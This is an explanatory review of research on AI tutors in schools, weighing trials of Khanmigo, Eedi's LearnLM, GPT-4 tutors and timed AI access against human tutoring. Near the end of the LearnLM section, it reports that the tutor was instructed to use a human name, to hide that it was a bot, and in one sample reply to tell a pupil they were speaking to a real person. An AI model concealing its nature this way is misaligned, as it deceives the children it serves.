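LLM tutors also have trouble stopping at the right time. In a simulated session from *DICE* (2026), a student answered correctly, but the tutor asked three more guiding questions before confirming the answer. In another, it responded "That's correct!" to a wrong answer. A tutor that told Owen his wrong answer was correct would do more harm than one that said nothing, because he might have caught the error himself. Both studies used simulated students, who can't get annoyed or lose confidence when asked an unnecessary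 question.

### Answers on demand

The best-known evidence that too much help can do harm comes from a trial in Turkey with nearly 1,000 high school maths students. It used GPT-4, so as a test of the technology it is now mainly of historical interest. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the American business school where some of the researchers work, describes three groups. One practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only their usual resources, such as the textbook.

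Students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students who had no AI, and those with GPT Tutor solved 127% more, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. On a later test without AI, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, report that GPT Tutor's safeguards largely removed this loss. Students who had used GPT Tutor therefore did about as well on the test as those who had practised without AI, despite solving far more problems in practice.

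Bastani and colleagues think that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, most of them just asked it for the answer, and it was right only 51% of the time. Some of the harm may have come from copying wrong answers, which a current model would seldom give to school maths problems. GPT Tutor had both the teachers' input and an instruction to give hints, unlike GPT Base, so the trial can't show how much of the difference in results came from withholding answers.

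It does clearly show the problem of late outcomes in a real school: practice results can rise while learning falls. A program designed to maximise correct answers during practice would have selected GPT Base over no AI, and students would have done worse in the test.

Many developers now instruct LLM tutors to reply with hints or questions instead of answers. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) calls the evidence for LLM tutors so far "discouraging", which is harsher than Northcutt and colleagues' one-hour trial would suggest. The paper also argues that students often learn less because they ask for answers and skip the effort that learning requires.

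Forbidding an AI tutor to give answers stops students from copying, but it is a crude way to decide how much to help, because a student who has tried six times gets the same treatment as one who hasn't started. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) points out that being stuck is productive only if the student eventually gets unstuck. The paper studies records from a chemistry tutor with restrictions of this kind, and treats it as an open question whether such tutors adjust their help when a student stays stuck.

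Another approach is to leave the AI as it is and control when students can use it. Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026), in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, tested this with 105 university students, who read three short texts about social media and self-image and answered multiple-choice questions on them. Some students could use an LLM throughout, some had no access, and for the rest a program decided when to unlock it. Everyone then played a drawing game to take their minds off the texts, and answered further questions without AI.

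Students with constant access scored an average of 4.03 out of 8, compared with 5.11 for those with timed access and 5.25 for those with no access. The timed group clearly did better than the constant-access group, by about 0.59 SD, but no better than the group without AI. Students in the timed group made about 2.5 requests to the LLM on average, compared with more than 11 in the constant-access group, and 43% of the timed group never used it. Timed access was therefore fairly close to a ban, and the result may mostly show that students learned more when they used the AI less.

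The experimenters also strongly encouraged students to use the LLM whenever it was available, which probably made constant access look worse than it would in ordinary study. Everyone in a session was in the same group and there were only nine sessions, so one noisy room or one set of tired students could have affected the averages. Rotter and colleagues suggest that timed access may also be better than none, because students made fewer mistakes while practising. But that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for gender.

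Their program used a simpler version of the method described above. It chose whether to unlock the LLM based on failed attempts, time on the task and whether the student had used AI on earlier tasks, without estimating probabilities for what the student understood. The researchers trained it on simulated students, using knowledge tracing with settings based on a pilot study of nine real students.

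They also chose what the program should aim for. It earned points when students completed tasks, got access to AI after struggling, or alternated between working with and without it, and lost points for slow progress and for giving access too early. The designers had already assumed that early access does harm, so the program couldn't be used to test whether it does. They drew on earlier research, including Kapur's, but they still had to pick the point values, just as someone has to pick the 3 and the 1.

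Timing may matter in ways that such a program doesn't track. Rotter and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which Jiayin Zhi, Harsh Kumar and Mina Lee set in advance when people could use AI on a critical-thinking task. The effect of that timing depended on how much time people had for the task. A student with ten minutes left may need help sooner than one with an hour.

Students in the timed group correctly judged whether their answers were right or wrong on 5.95 of the 8 questions, compared with 5.17 for the group with constant access. Students who can tell when they are wrong are more likely to know when to ask for help. If constant help weakens that ability, a tutor that waits for questions will work worst for the students who have relied on it most.

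Some students in the timed group also worked out that wrong answers unlocked the LLM. One admitted being "tempted to answer wrong purposely" when they didn't want to do the thinking themselves. The program would have counted those answers as failed attempts by a struggling student.

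## Responding to a student who stops trying

A student who gives wrong answers on purpose to unlock an LLM leaves a record of it, but silence is harder to interpret. In the invented fractions lesson, Farah has stopped writing. A harder problem might bring her back if she is bored, but would probably make things worse if she is ashamed of her last mistake. If she slept badly, she may need a lighter afternoon. She may also be thinking, in which case her teacher should leave her alone.

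Han wants teachers to stay in charge of responding to disengaged students, with AI as at most a "supplementary reference". Software can already detect many students who have stopped working, but it is much less clear whether software can identify why they stopped or get them to start again.

### Why students stop

Han explains disengagement with situated expectancy-value theory, which the psychologists Jacquelynne Eccles and Allan Wigfield set out in 2020 as a revision of their earlier work. Students need to expect to succeed and have some reason to value the task. They may enjoy it, expect it to be useful later, or care about being the kind of person who is good at it. They also weigh drawbacks such as the effort, missing out on other things they could be doing, and the risk of feeling stupid. "Situated" means that these judgments depend on the setting. Farah might expect to do well on a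 worksheet at home and badly on the same worksheet beside Owen.

A rough calculation shows why the cause matters. Suppose Farah multiplies her chance of success by the value of succeeding, subtracts the cost of trying, and works only if the result is above zero. Eccles and Wigfield don't propose this formula. The last column gives the result if her teacher offers an easier problem that raises her chance of success to 85%.

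| Farah's state | Chance of success | Value | Cost | Result | With an easier problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good day | 80% | 10 | 5 | +3 | +3.5 |
| She expects to fail | 40% | 10 | 5 | −1 | +3.5 |
| She sees no point in the work | 80% | 5 | 5 | −1 | −0.75 |
| She is afraid of looking stupid | 80% | 10 | 9 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the last three rows of the table, the student stops working, and her silence looks the same each time. An easier problem gets her started again only if she stopped because she expected to fail. If she sees no point in the work, she needs a reason to do it. If she is afraid of looking stupid, letting her try in private would help more.

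Han concludes that teachers have to recognise when a student's confidence, effort and strategy don't fit together, and that students need a relationship with someone who can help them adjust. The theory supports fitting the response to the cause of the problem, but it doesn't follow that the response has to come from a person. An AI tutor may have an advantage with a student who fears embarrassment, since no classmate sees her mistakes, but it is probably at a disadvantage with a student who would work mainly to please her teacher.

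### What software can detect

Ryan Baker, Albert Corbett and Kenneth Koedinger built an early detector of students who "game the system", or exploit the program to get through the work without learning. A student might click through hints until the answer appears, or type 1, 2, 3 and so on until the program accepts a number. The detector searched the tutor's records for signs of gaming, and the researchers published a comparison of its results with classroom observers' notes in 2004. At its best setting, the detector caught 88% of the students who gamed and learned little, and wrongly flagged 15% of those who hadn't gamed.

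In a class of thirty with three such students, the detector would typically flag two or three of them, along with about four who had done nothing wrong. It was no better than chance at finding students who gamed the system but still did well. Some of these students may have been skipping steps they already understood, so the same behaviour can be harmless in one student and a warning sign in another.

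Feelings are harder to detect from clicks than behaviour is. In 2013 Zachary Pardos, Baker and colleagues reported on detectors for ASSISTments, an online maths platform. Given one stretch of work where a student was gaming and one where the student wasn't, the detector correctly identified the gaming about 80% of the time. For boredom the figure was about 63%, where guessing would get 50%. The researchers again relied on classroom observers, who judged from the outside whether a student was bored, so even a perfect score would only have shown that the detector matched their judgments.

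A camera or microphone could pick up some of the signs that teachers use, such as a slumped posture or a flat voice. But since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in education and at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythm. A program may still draw conclusions from what Farah writes, and the ban doesn't cover a gaming detector that uses only answers and hint requests.

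The Act's preamble doesn't count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions. A camera system that detected that Farah was tired might be lawful, while one that inferred she was bored or ashamed would not be. According to the preamble, systems that infer emotions are also unreliable because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Teachers can misread a student's face for the same reason, but they can ask the student what they are feeling, and the law doesn't stop them from guessing. Teachers in Europe can therefore use evidence that software mostly can't, though this advantage would disappear if the law changed.

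Detecting disengagement is useful only if someone or something then reverses it. In 2006, Baker and colleagues tested Scooter, an animated dog that looked displeased when students gamed the system and gave them extra exercises on the steps they had skipped. Students with Scooter gamed less, and those who received many extra exercises learned considerably more than gaming students usually did. The program didn't have to identify why a student was gaming, because it only had to make gaming a slower way to finish. This approach wouldn't help much with a student who has stopped answering altogether.

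Another option is to alert a teacher. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Kenneth Holstein and colleagues on a tool that directed teachers to the students who most needed help while a class worked with an AI tutor. Those students did better on a later test than students in ordinary classes. The program only has to give the teacher a name, and the teacher can walk over and find out the rest.

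### The five percent problem

These methods all depend on students logging in, and many don't. In *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024), Laurence Holt notes that studies of maths software often report good results for students who used it as recommended, but very few students do. Khan Academy recommends at least 30 minutes a week, and in one study of its platform only 4.7% of students managed that. Holt compares this to a doctor who prescribes a drug to 100 patients and finds that 95 didn't take it as directed.

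*The solution for the 'other 95 percent' to learn math* (Horn, 2024) lists the gains from the studies Holt examined. The roughly 5% of students in each study who used the programs as recommended gained 0.26 standard deviations (SD) with Khan Academy, 0.20 with DreamBox, 0.22 with i-Ready and 0.14 with IXL. If 4.7% of students gained 0.26 SD from Khan Academy and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be about 0.01 SD.

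Even the 0.26 SD is probably too high, because students who practise every week may be the ones who would have improved anyway. In *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2026), Taryn Eames and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.0047 SD for each hour of practice a year on Khan Academy, according to Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026). At that rate, half an hour a week over a 36-week school year, or 18 hours, would add about 0.085 SD, a third of 0.26 SD.

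Some users who met the recommendation surely did more than the minimum, and Eames and colleagues found larger gains, 0.0086 SD an hour, in classes where students mastered skills efficiently as they practised. But the median American user practised for only a few hours a year, and weaker students gained less from each hour.

There is no similar figure for ordinary lessons, because nobody records how many minutes each student spends thinking about the maths. A school would mark Farah present whether or not she was working. Software may look worse on this measure partly because it logs students' activity.

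### Adding a person

In *Access is Not Enough* (June 2026), Carly Robinson and colleagues at Stanford report two randomised trials testing whether a person could get children to use an AI reading tutor more. The children were elementary pupils, most from low-income families. Some worked on the platform alone. The others worked in small groups with a human tutor who encouraged them, set expectations for the group and fixed technical problems, but did not teach reading.

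In District A, the trial took place in after-school programmes and included 174 pupils in first to fifth grade. The tutors were programme staff. In District B, it took place during the school day and included 181 pupils in first to third grade. The tutors were middle-school students.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils working alone who ever used the platform | 61% | 53% |
| Their average use, minutes a week | 2.2 | 5.2 |
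| Minutes a week added by a human tutor | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Stories a week, working alone | 0.28 | 1.14 |
| Stories a week added by a human tutor | 0.20 (71%) | 0.92 (80%) |
| Effect on reading scores | −0.05 SD | −0.13 SD |

The average minutes include pupils who never logged in. The one-minute increase in District A was only marginally significant, but the increases in stories were clearer. They are also more impressive than they look, because pupils with tutors had about 15 minutes per session for the platform, compared with 30 for pupils working alone. The rest of the tutored session went to a check-in and a chat at the end. If every planned session had taken place, pupils with tutors in District B would have used about a third of the time set aside for the platform, compared with less than a tenth for pupils working alone.

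Neither effect on reading scores was statistically significant. The tutors added only about 22 minutes of reading over the whole trial in District A and about 98 minutes in District B, so large gains were unlikely. The trials were also too small to rule out modest effects in either direction. The platform's provider says that pupils typically start to benefit at around 30 minutes a week. At one small school in District B, the 12 pupils with tutors averaged 27 minutes a week, but pupils working alone there already averaged 18.

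The pupils may not have been the problem. In weeks when pupils working alone used the platform at all, they averaged 13 minutes in District A and 26 in District B. Their overall weekly averages were so low because they used it in only about four weeks of a trial that lasted between 14 and 31. Some children may have repeatedly refused to log in, but it is at least as likely that many sessions were cancelled or used for something else. If so, a human tutor may have helped partly by making sure that sessions happened, and a stricter timetable could do the same.

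The results support the view that people are needed, because children given the same software did more with a person beside them. They give less support to Han's view that the person must exercise professional judgment. The tutors in District B were children whom their schools chose because they did well in English and had a free period. If a thirteen-year-old with some training can get children to read 80% more stories, the benefit may come from company and the sense that somebody expects you to read. Robinson and colleagues also didn't compare the tutors with cheaper options, such as a prize or a reminder from the class teacher.

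Among pupils working alone, those who used the platform tended to be stronger readers and were less likely to receive special education. A school that left children to use it by themselves would therefore tend to reach those who needed it least.

Two studies at American middle schools followed students who used maths software with tutors on a video call. *Human Tutoring Improves the Impact of AI Tutor Use on Learning Outcomes* (Gurung, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared about 360 seventh-graders who had tutors with about 320 from the year before who had only the software. The tutors were undergraduates who moved between students, giving each one five to eight minutes a week.

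At first, students with tutors spent 1.68 hours a month on the program, compared with 1.37 for the earlier group. But their time fell by about 0.08 hours each month while the earlier group's held steady, and at that rate the lead would disappear in about four months. Novelty may explain some of the early rise. Students with tutors still finished the year working on lessons 0.36 grade levels higher, although the two groups did equally well overall on the state test.

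Students also seemed to gain more from time on the program when they had a tutor. Each extra 3.26 hours was associated with a gain of 0.28 SD on the state test for students with tutors and 0.06 SD for those without. The tutors may have made practice more productive, or the students who practised most may also have made the best use of a tutor. The researchers matched the two groups on background and earlier scores but did not assign students at random, so they can't rule out other differences between the two years.

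The 2026 study by Gurung and colleagues compared the same students' use of IXL, a practice platform, on its own in the autumn and with remote tutors in the spring. Among students near the middle of their grade, time on the program rose by 25%, or 1.3 hours over ten weeks. Tutors regularly visited students in the lower half of each grade, while those in the upper half had to ask for help. Time on the program rose by about the same amount for both groups.

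This result fits the trial of middle-school tutors, because students seem to have worked longer even when a tutor came only on request. But spring differs from autumn in other ways, such as the approach of state tests, and no group went without tutors in the spring.

### A tutor that students seldom asked

Schools can solve part of the problem without extra people by scheduling time for practice. Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo, Khan Academy's LLM tutor, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years. Within each school, they randomly chose one or two grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in the remedial maths sessions their students already attended. Students in the chosen grades practised for an average of 30 minutes a week, which is about what the developer recommends and far more than most students do when practice is voluntary.

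They rarely talked to the AI, however. Records from the second year cover 563 students, and all but 4% of them sent Khanmigo a message at some point. But on two practice days out of three, the typical student sent none. Even in exercise sessions that included a mistake, the typical student contacted it only 17% of the time. Oreopoulos and Low sorted the messages by type:

| Type of message | Share |
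|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or asking for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

A student who types only "48" may be cooperating rather than disengaged, since Khanmigo is designed to ask questions. Silence after a mistake is harder to explain as cooperation. One student, lightly paraphrased by the researchers, told Khanmigo to hand over the answer because "I already got it wrong so theres no point doing it again". In expectancy-value theory, this student may have expected to succeed on a second try but saw no value in it. A better explanation wouldn't change that, but letting a corrected answer count towards the mark might.

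In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open by default, so students no longer had to click to open it. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students sent messages. Khan Academy's leaders have since said that the tutor was "a non-event" for most students, and the organisation has redesigned it to take a more active part when students practise. That version reached schools after the trial ended, so the trial didn't test whether it works better.

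Students in the randomly chosen grades gained about 0.06 SD a year more than those in the other grades. This is close to what Khan Academy practice seems to achieve without an AI tutor, and practice probably explains most of it. Sal Khan's *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* instead emphasises 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation. That figure is the second-year difference between the two groups of grades, 0.084 SD, divided by the share of students still taking part, about 60%. It is more trustworthy than the gains Holt criticised because it doesn't come from comparing keen students with the rest, but it is an estimate for the whole programme and doesn't show what Khanmigo added.

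Developers can also build the help into the exercise. Oreopoulos and Low describe a companion experiment in the same district in which researchers varied whether students had to use an AI tutor after a mistake. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) reports that, among more than 6,000 middle-school students, those with AI support moved more slowly and attempted fewer questions but answered more accurately. It is easy to make a student open a conversation in a single lesson, but it is less clear whether students would still be reading the replies months later.

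### Two problems a week in Arizona

The best evidence against the five percent problem comes from Goblins, a maths practice website with an AI tutor that students can talk to aloud. In a study released in October 2026, Jing Liu of the University of Maryland followed 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, over a school year. Barshay reports that half of them solved at least two problems a week. That half included English learners and students with disabilities, who are often hard to engage. Some teachers didn't use Goblins, so the share among students whose teachers did may have been higher.

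Liu suspects that students liked talking to a cartoon avatar of their own teacher, which could reply in English, Spanish and six other languages. If so, an AI tutor can hold students' attention better than older software did, though this may be partly because it looked like their teacher. Teachers also chose which problems to assign and could add their own, so a student who did two problems a week may have been doing what the teacher had asked.

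Two problems, which Goblins says take about five minutes, is also a much lower threshold than the usual half hour a week. Only 6% of the students used the site that much, so Goblins did about as badly as other programs by the standard Holt applied to them. The lower threshold may still be reasonable if five minutes is enough to help. Students who reached it scored 0.11 SD higher on the end-of-year maths test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. But they may have been more motivated, so the study can't show that Goblins caused the difference. The company's website gives a figure of about 0.24 SD for what appears to be the same study.

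An AI assistant can also reduce participation, as it did among college students in Liu's other study, a randomised trial at Maryland. Participation seems to depend a good deal on what adults ask of students. Naim (2026) reports in *We built the AI study tool every parent wants* that only about 10% of students used his company's maths app on their own. When human tutors began choosing exercises and following up at the next lesson, more than half of the students who received assignments completed them. This comparison is weak evidence because Naim sells human tutoring combined with AI, and the two percentages measure different things. It also can't separate the effect of having a tutor from the effect of having homework. To do that, a company could give every student the same assignments and reminders, and randomly choose whether they came from the app or from a tutor the student knew.

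## What trials of AI tutors show about learning

More practice is useful only if students learn from it. To find out, researchers have to compare students who use an AI tutor with students who don't. How well this comparison tests Han's claim depends on what the students without the tutor get instead.

Testing whether a machine can do part of a teacher's work as well as a teacher requires comparing it with a person. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with college students in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*. Some students learned from an AI tutor and others in a class built around activities. They found that the AI tutor worked better.

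A trial that compares an AI tutor with weaker help, or with none, doesn't show whether the tutor does better or worse than a teacher would. FutureEd describes a 2026 study of an AI tutor called Numi, which walked students through a problem as soon as they got it wrong. Students without Numi could look at a worked example instead. The researchers think Numi helped because students can skim a worked example without finding out where they went wrong. That is a reason to use Numi while the teacher is busy with someone else.

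Other trials add an AI tutor to a course that a teacher already runs, as Oreopoulos and Low did with Khanmigo in Tennessee. These trials measure what the software contributes to a teacher's work, so even a very large benefit wouldn't show that the software would be effective without the teacher.

### Human tutors and older programs

In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that students with a personal tutor did about two standard deviations better than students in an ordinary class. Many people took this as the standard a machine would have to reach. In 2011 the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn reviewed several decades of experiments and found a much smaller advantage for human tutors. He also sorted tutoring programs by how closely they followed a student's work.

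| Kind of tutoring | What the student gets feedback on | Effect compared with no tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-based program | The final answer | 0.31 SD |
| Step-based program | Each step of the working | 0.76 SD |
| Substep-based program | The reasoning within a step | 0.40 SD |
| Human tutor | Anything the student says or writes | 0.79 SD |

An answer-based program would mark Owen's 2/7 wrong, while a step-based program would respond as soon as he tried to add without finding a common denominator. Step-based programs were almost as effective as human tutors, and giving feedback in finer detail brought no further gain.

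VanLehn doubted that detailed diagnosis explains why human tutors are effective, because studies had found that tutors seldom worked out exactly what a student misunderstood. If he was right, a tutor can do well without much of the judgment Han describes, at least when helping one student through well-defined problems.

Most of those programs taught subjects such as maths and physics, where designers could list the steps in advance. In those subjects, the ones that tutored step by step roughly matched human tutors long before LLMs existed, but schools kept employing teachers. Guiding one student through a set problem is only a small part of a teacher's job, so a program that does it as well as a human tutor can still be far from replacing a teacher.

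### An AI tutor with a teacher checking its messages

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial that compared supervised AI tutoring with human tutors in five British schools. The trial included 165 pupils aged 13 to 15, whose classes already spent an hour a week on Eedi's maths platform. For seven weeks in May and June 2025, pupils received help whenever they got the first question on a topic wrong.

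The platform gave 91 of the pupils a written hint and the other 74 a typed conversation. For each conversation, it chose at random whether a human tutor would write the messages or LearnLM would draft them for a tutor to approve, edit or replace. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers, and they worked with and without LearnLM on the same days. The pupil's screen looked the same in either case.

| Share of pupils who answered correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a tutor checking |
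|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, tried again | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question on the topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best evidence of learning. Pupils can correct an answer because a tutor has just led them to the right option, but they attempted the next topic without that help. Human tutors beat the hints by 26 percentage points when pupils retried the same question, but by only 4.5 points on the next topic. Counting only corrected mistakes would greatly overestimate what either kind of tutoring achieved.

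On the next topic, pupils who had worked with supervised LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those who had worked with a human tutor alone. The uncertainty range for this difference runs from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead, so chance could explain the whole lead. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better. On this measure, it was probably about as good as a human tutor or better.

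Even this measure covers only one multiple-choice question, which a pupil who guessed would get right a quarter of the time. Because each session was randomly assigned, the same pupil could have LearnLM for one topic and a human tutor for the next. This design compares single sessions efficiently, but it can't show the effect of a whole term with either tutor. Google and Eedi were also testing their own product.

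The tutors knew which kind of session they were in, and one said she had come to feel disappointed when she didn't get the AI's suggestions. She may have put less effort into those sessions. On the other hand, three of the five tutors interviewed said they had learned from LearnLM's messages. If they applied those lessons in sessions without the AI, the trial would understate LearnLM's advantage.

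### Why LearnLM may have done better

Eedi's *AI in education 7 five things I learned* offers an explanation. The human tutors tended to identify and fix the misconception as fast as they could, so they skipped getting pupils to reflect on their own thinking. LearnLM's instructions were to ask questions and not to give the answer. One tutor told the interviewers that she used to try to find the misconception herself, but that LearnLM asked pupils why they thought their answer was right.

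Conversations with the supervised AI were also longer on average, Eedi's Bibi Groot told the American news station KRDO. Pupils may have learned more simply because they spent more time on the mistake. Another tutor said the AI gave the kind of feedback they would like to give if they had more time. This suggests that the human tutors lacked time more than judgment, and that a tutor with fewer pupils might have done as well as LearnLM.

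LearnLM also didn't have to work out what a pupil was thinking, because people had diagnosed the mistakes in advance for a library of more than 60,000 questions. Every wrong option on an Eedi question corresponds to a common misconception, and the platform put an explanation of that misconception into LearnLM's instructions. In a system like this, Owen's answer of 2/7 would come with the note "adds the denominators".

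That is evidence against Han's view that assessment and feedback can't be separated. Given only a short label, a question and a wrong answer, LearnLM drafted messages that teachers usually approved. But the trial provides little evidence about whether an LLM could have made the diagnosis itself. The method also depends on questions with a few predictable wrong answers. The LearnLM Team says the result is only limited evidence about subjects such as history and literature, where students have to interpret and argue.

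### What the tutors changed

The tutors left 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The more familiar figure of 76.4% includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji.

Even a high approval rate can leave tutors with a lot to do. They stepped in about once every four messages, and a school that removed them would lose those changes. If every draft had been equally likely to need changes, only about 23% of conversations with five drafts would have needed none. The real share may have been higher, because tutors probably made several changes in some difficult conversations and none in many easy ones.

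Their reasons fit Han's account fairly well. Of the 926 drafts they changed, 44.3% needed a different pace, generally because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had had enough. One tutor described pupils getting frustrated and losing all interest in the question. Another recalled LearnLM pushing for a deeper discussion with a child who had the right answer and only wanted to leave. All five tutors interviewed raised this problem.

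A further 19.5% of the changes concerned tone or personality. One tutor liked to greet a pupil she had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because the platform gave it no record of earlier sessions. Eedi could provide those records without improving the model. Pace is harder to fix. The LearnLM Team calls the choice between pushing a student and easing off a "constant judgment call" and says it remains a fundamental challenge for current AI systems.

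LearnLM's instructions contributed to the problem. They required it to let pupils go if they asked, but also allowed it to ask further questions after a right answer, in case the pupil had guessed. A teacher can often tell whether a pupil is guessing. A better rule might have prevented some of the unwanted questions, though more lucky guesses would have gone unnoticed.

Mistakes in the maths were a much smaller problem. A review after the trial found five factual errors and no harmful messages. But it seems to have covered only the drafts that tutors had changed, so it would have missed errors in drafts they approved unchanged.

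The pupils also didn't know when they were talking to an AI. They had agreed to take part knowing that tutors might use AI support, but LearnLM's instructions gave it a human name and told it not to reveal that it was a bot. One sample reply to a rude pupil reminded them that they were speaking to a real person. Children in the American reading trials did more when a person sat with them, so Eedi's pupils might have tried less hard with a tutor they knew was a machine.

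### A larger trial on the same platform

Eedi began a second trial with Google DeepMind in April 2026. According to Eedi's *Launched*, it involved 1,525 students at ten schools and was to last 12 weeks, with results due in summer 2026. Each student stayed in one of four groups throughout:

- written and recorded materials
- a supervised AI tutor that knew the question and the likely misconception
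- the same AI tutor with added information about the student
- a human tutor working alone

The main outcome is a standardised maths test from another company, which is a much better measure than the next question on Eedi.

The comparison between the two AI groups bears on Han's argument about information. In Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the better-informed AI receives the student's past results, earlier misconceptions and place in the curriculum. If this makes a large difference, a tutor who knows only the current mistake lacks important information. If it makes none, either the feedback needs little background or these records are a poor substitute for what a teacher knows.

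If the trial found no difference between the two AI groups, the result would be hard to interpret. With the planned 1,200 students, Eedi Labs expected a 58.6% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 standard deviations, so the trial would miss a benefit of that size about four times in ten. The chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations was 99.2%. The trial also can't show how the AI would do alone, because a person checks every message in both groups.

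### A teacher, a chatbot and a search engine

Students used an AI tutor without that kind of supervision in Ennion and McLellan's experiment at an English sixth-form college, which Ennion (2025) describes in *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors*. The students chose how many of eight maths questions to attempt. The questions got steadily harder and were meant to be beyond what the students could be expected to do at A level, the exams English students take at 18. The researchers randomly gave each student a human teacher, a simplified version of Khanmigo called Tutor Me, or the open internet.

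The students worked in two 20-minute rounds, according to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, carried by 东方财富网 (2026) as *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师*. The teacher and the AI both gave hints but not answers, and the researchers switched off the search engine's AI features. They analysed 149 students' answers and 154 questionnaires.

Students with the teacher solved the most questions overall. They also reported the biggest fall in perceived difficulty between the rounds, even though the questions got harder. Students with the AI tutor reported significantly more effort in the second round than those with the teacher.

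| Support | Students who felt stressed afterwards |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 5.8% |
| AI tutor | 19.2% |
| Search engine | 32% |

With 154 questionnaires, these percentages correspond to about 3 students out of 52 with the teacher, 10 out of 52 with the AI and 16 out of 50 with the search engine. The gap of about seven students between the teacher and the AI is close to what chance could produce. The gap between the teacher and the search engine is much harder to attribute to chance.

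Students' greater effort with the AI could be good or bad. The AI may have left them to do more of the useful thinking, as advocates of productive failure would hope, or its hints may have been less helpful, so that students worked harder for fewer answers. A test a week later, without any help, could separate these explanations. But the experiment measured what students did while they still had their tutor or search engine, so it is better evidence about support during hard work than about learning.

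Afterwards, the researchers asked students to choose the difficulty of hypothetical future questions. The three groups did not differ significantly, and students' choices depended mostly on how much they had liked a challenge before the tutoring. Forty minutes of any kind of tutoring was unlikely to change that preference.

Ennion concludes that AI tutors seem to help students keep going, while teachers are better at noticing confusion and frustration and adjusting to them. This agrees with Han, and with the changes Eedi's tutors made to LearnLM's drafts. But all the students came from one college. The human results may also depend on one person's skill, because Ennion's grant paid for "a human teacher". A different teacher could have produced a larger gap or none.

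A separate study from the same university appeared a week later. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that teaching maths with AI was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes adds that one AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback. These findings, like the LearnLM tutors' edits, suggest that accuracy and good feedback are different skills.

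### An assistant that few students opened

The University of Maryland's trial produced the most alarming figures. Liu, Sweet and colleagues followed 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors through the autumn semester of 2025 for *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. According to Barshay, the university was planning to offer an AI assistant to all 40,000 of its students, and its provost, who co-wrote the paper, asked Liu to test it first.

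The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose half to add the assistant to their course websites. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on materials each instructor selected. The other instructors taught as usual.

In courses taught by instructors from both groups, final grades were 0.37 SD lower in the classes with the assistant. Recorded participation, which included quizzes, discussion posts and submitted assignments, was 0.90 SD lower. Students also visited the course pages less and were active on fewer days. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, but this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to go to college.

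A fall of 0.37 SD would take a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Bartanen (2026), an education professor, argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that the trial can't support such a conclusion. Bartanen calls many of the trial's main claims "at best, unsupported and, at worst, just plain wrong".

The critique's strongest point comes from the paper's own data. Only about 15% of the students who could use the assistant ever did, and about 40% of those had just one session. Most courses had almost no use. If the assistant affected only the students who opened it, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD to lower the average by 0.37 SD, and their participation would have had to fall by 6 SD, neither of which is believable.

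If the losses were real, most of them must have had another cause. Liu and colleagues point to the wider use of AI at the university and in society. An official assistant might make students feel freer to use ChatGPT on their coursework, for example, even if they never open the assistant. Instructors might also answer fewer questions or set fewer online activities once they think students have help elsewhere. Any of these changes would appear in the trial as an effect of access and would matter to a university, but none would show that students learn badly from an AI tutor.

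Survey answers only weakly support this explanation. Students who used the assistant were more likely than their classmates to say they had asked the instructor fewer questions. But students chose whether to use it, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

Chance is another possibility. The trial had thousands of students, but it randomly assigned only 30 instructors, who differ in how strictly they grade and how much they ask students to do online. If instructors' average grades have a standard deviation of 0.4 SD, then with 15 instructors in each group, a gap of at least 0.29 SD in either direction would appear about one time in twenty even if the assistant had no effect. Comparing instructors who teach the same course reduces this problem, but two instructors can teach the same course very differently.

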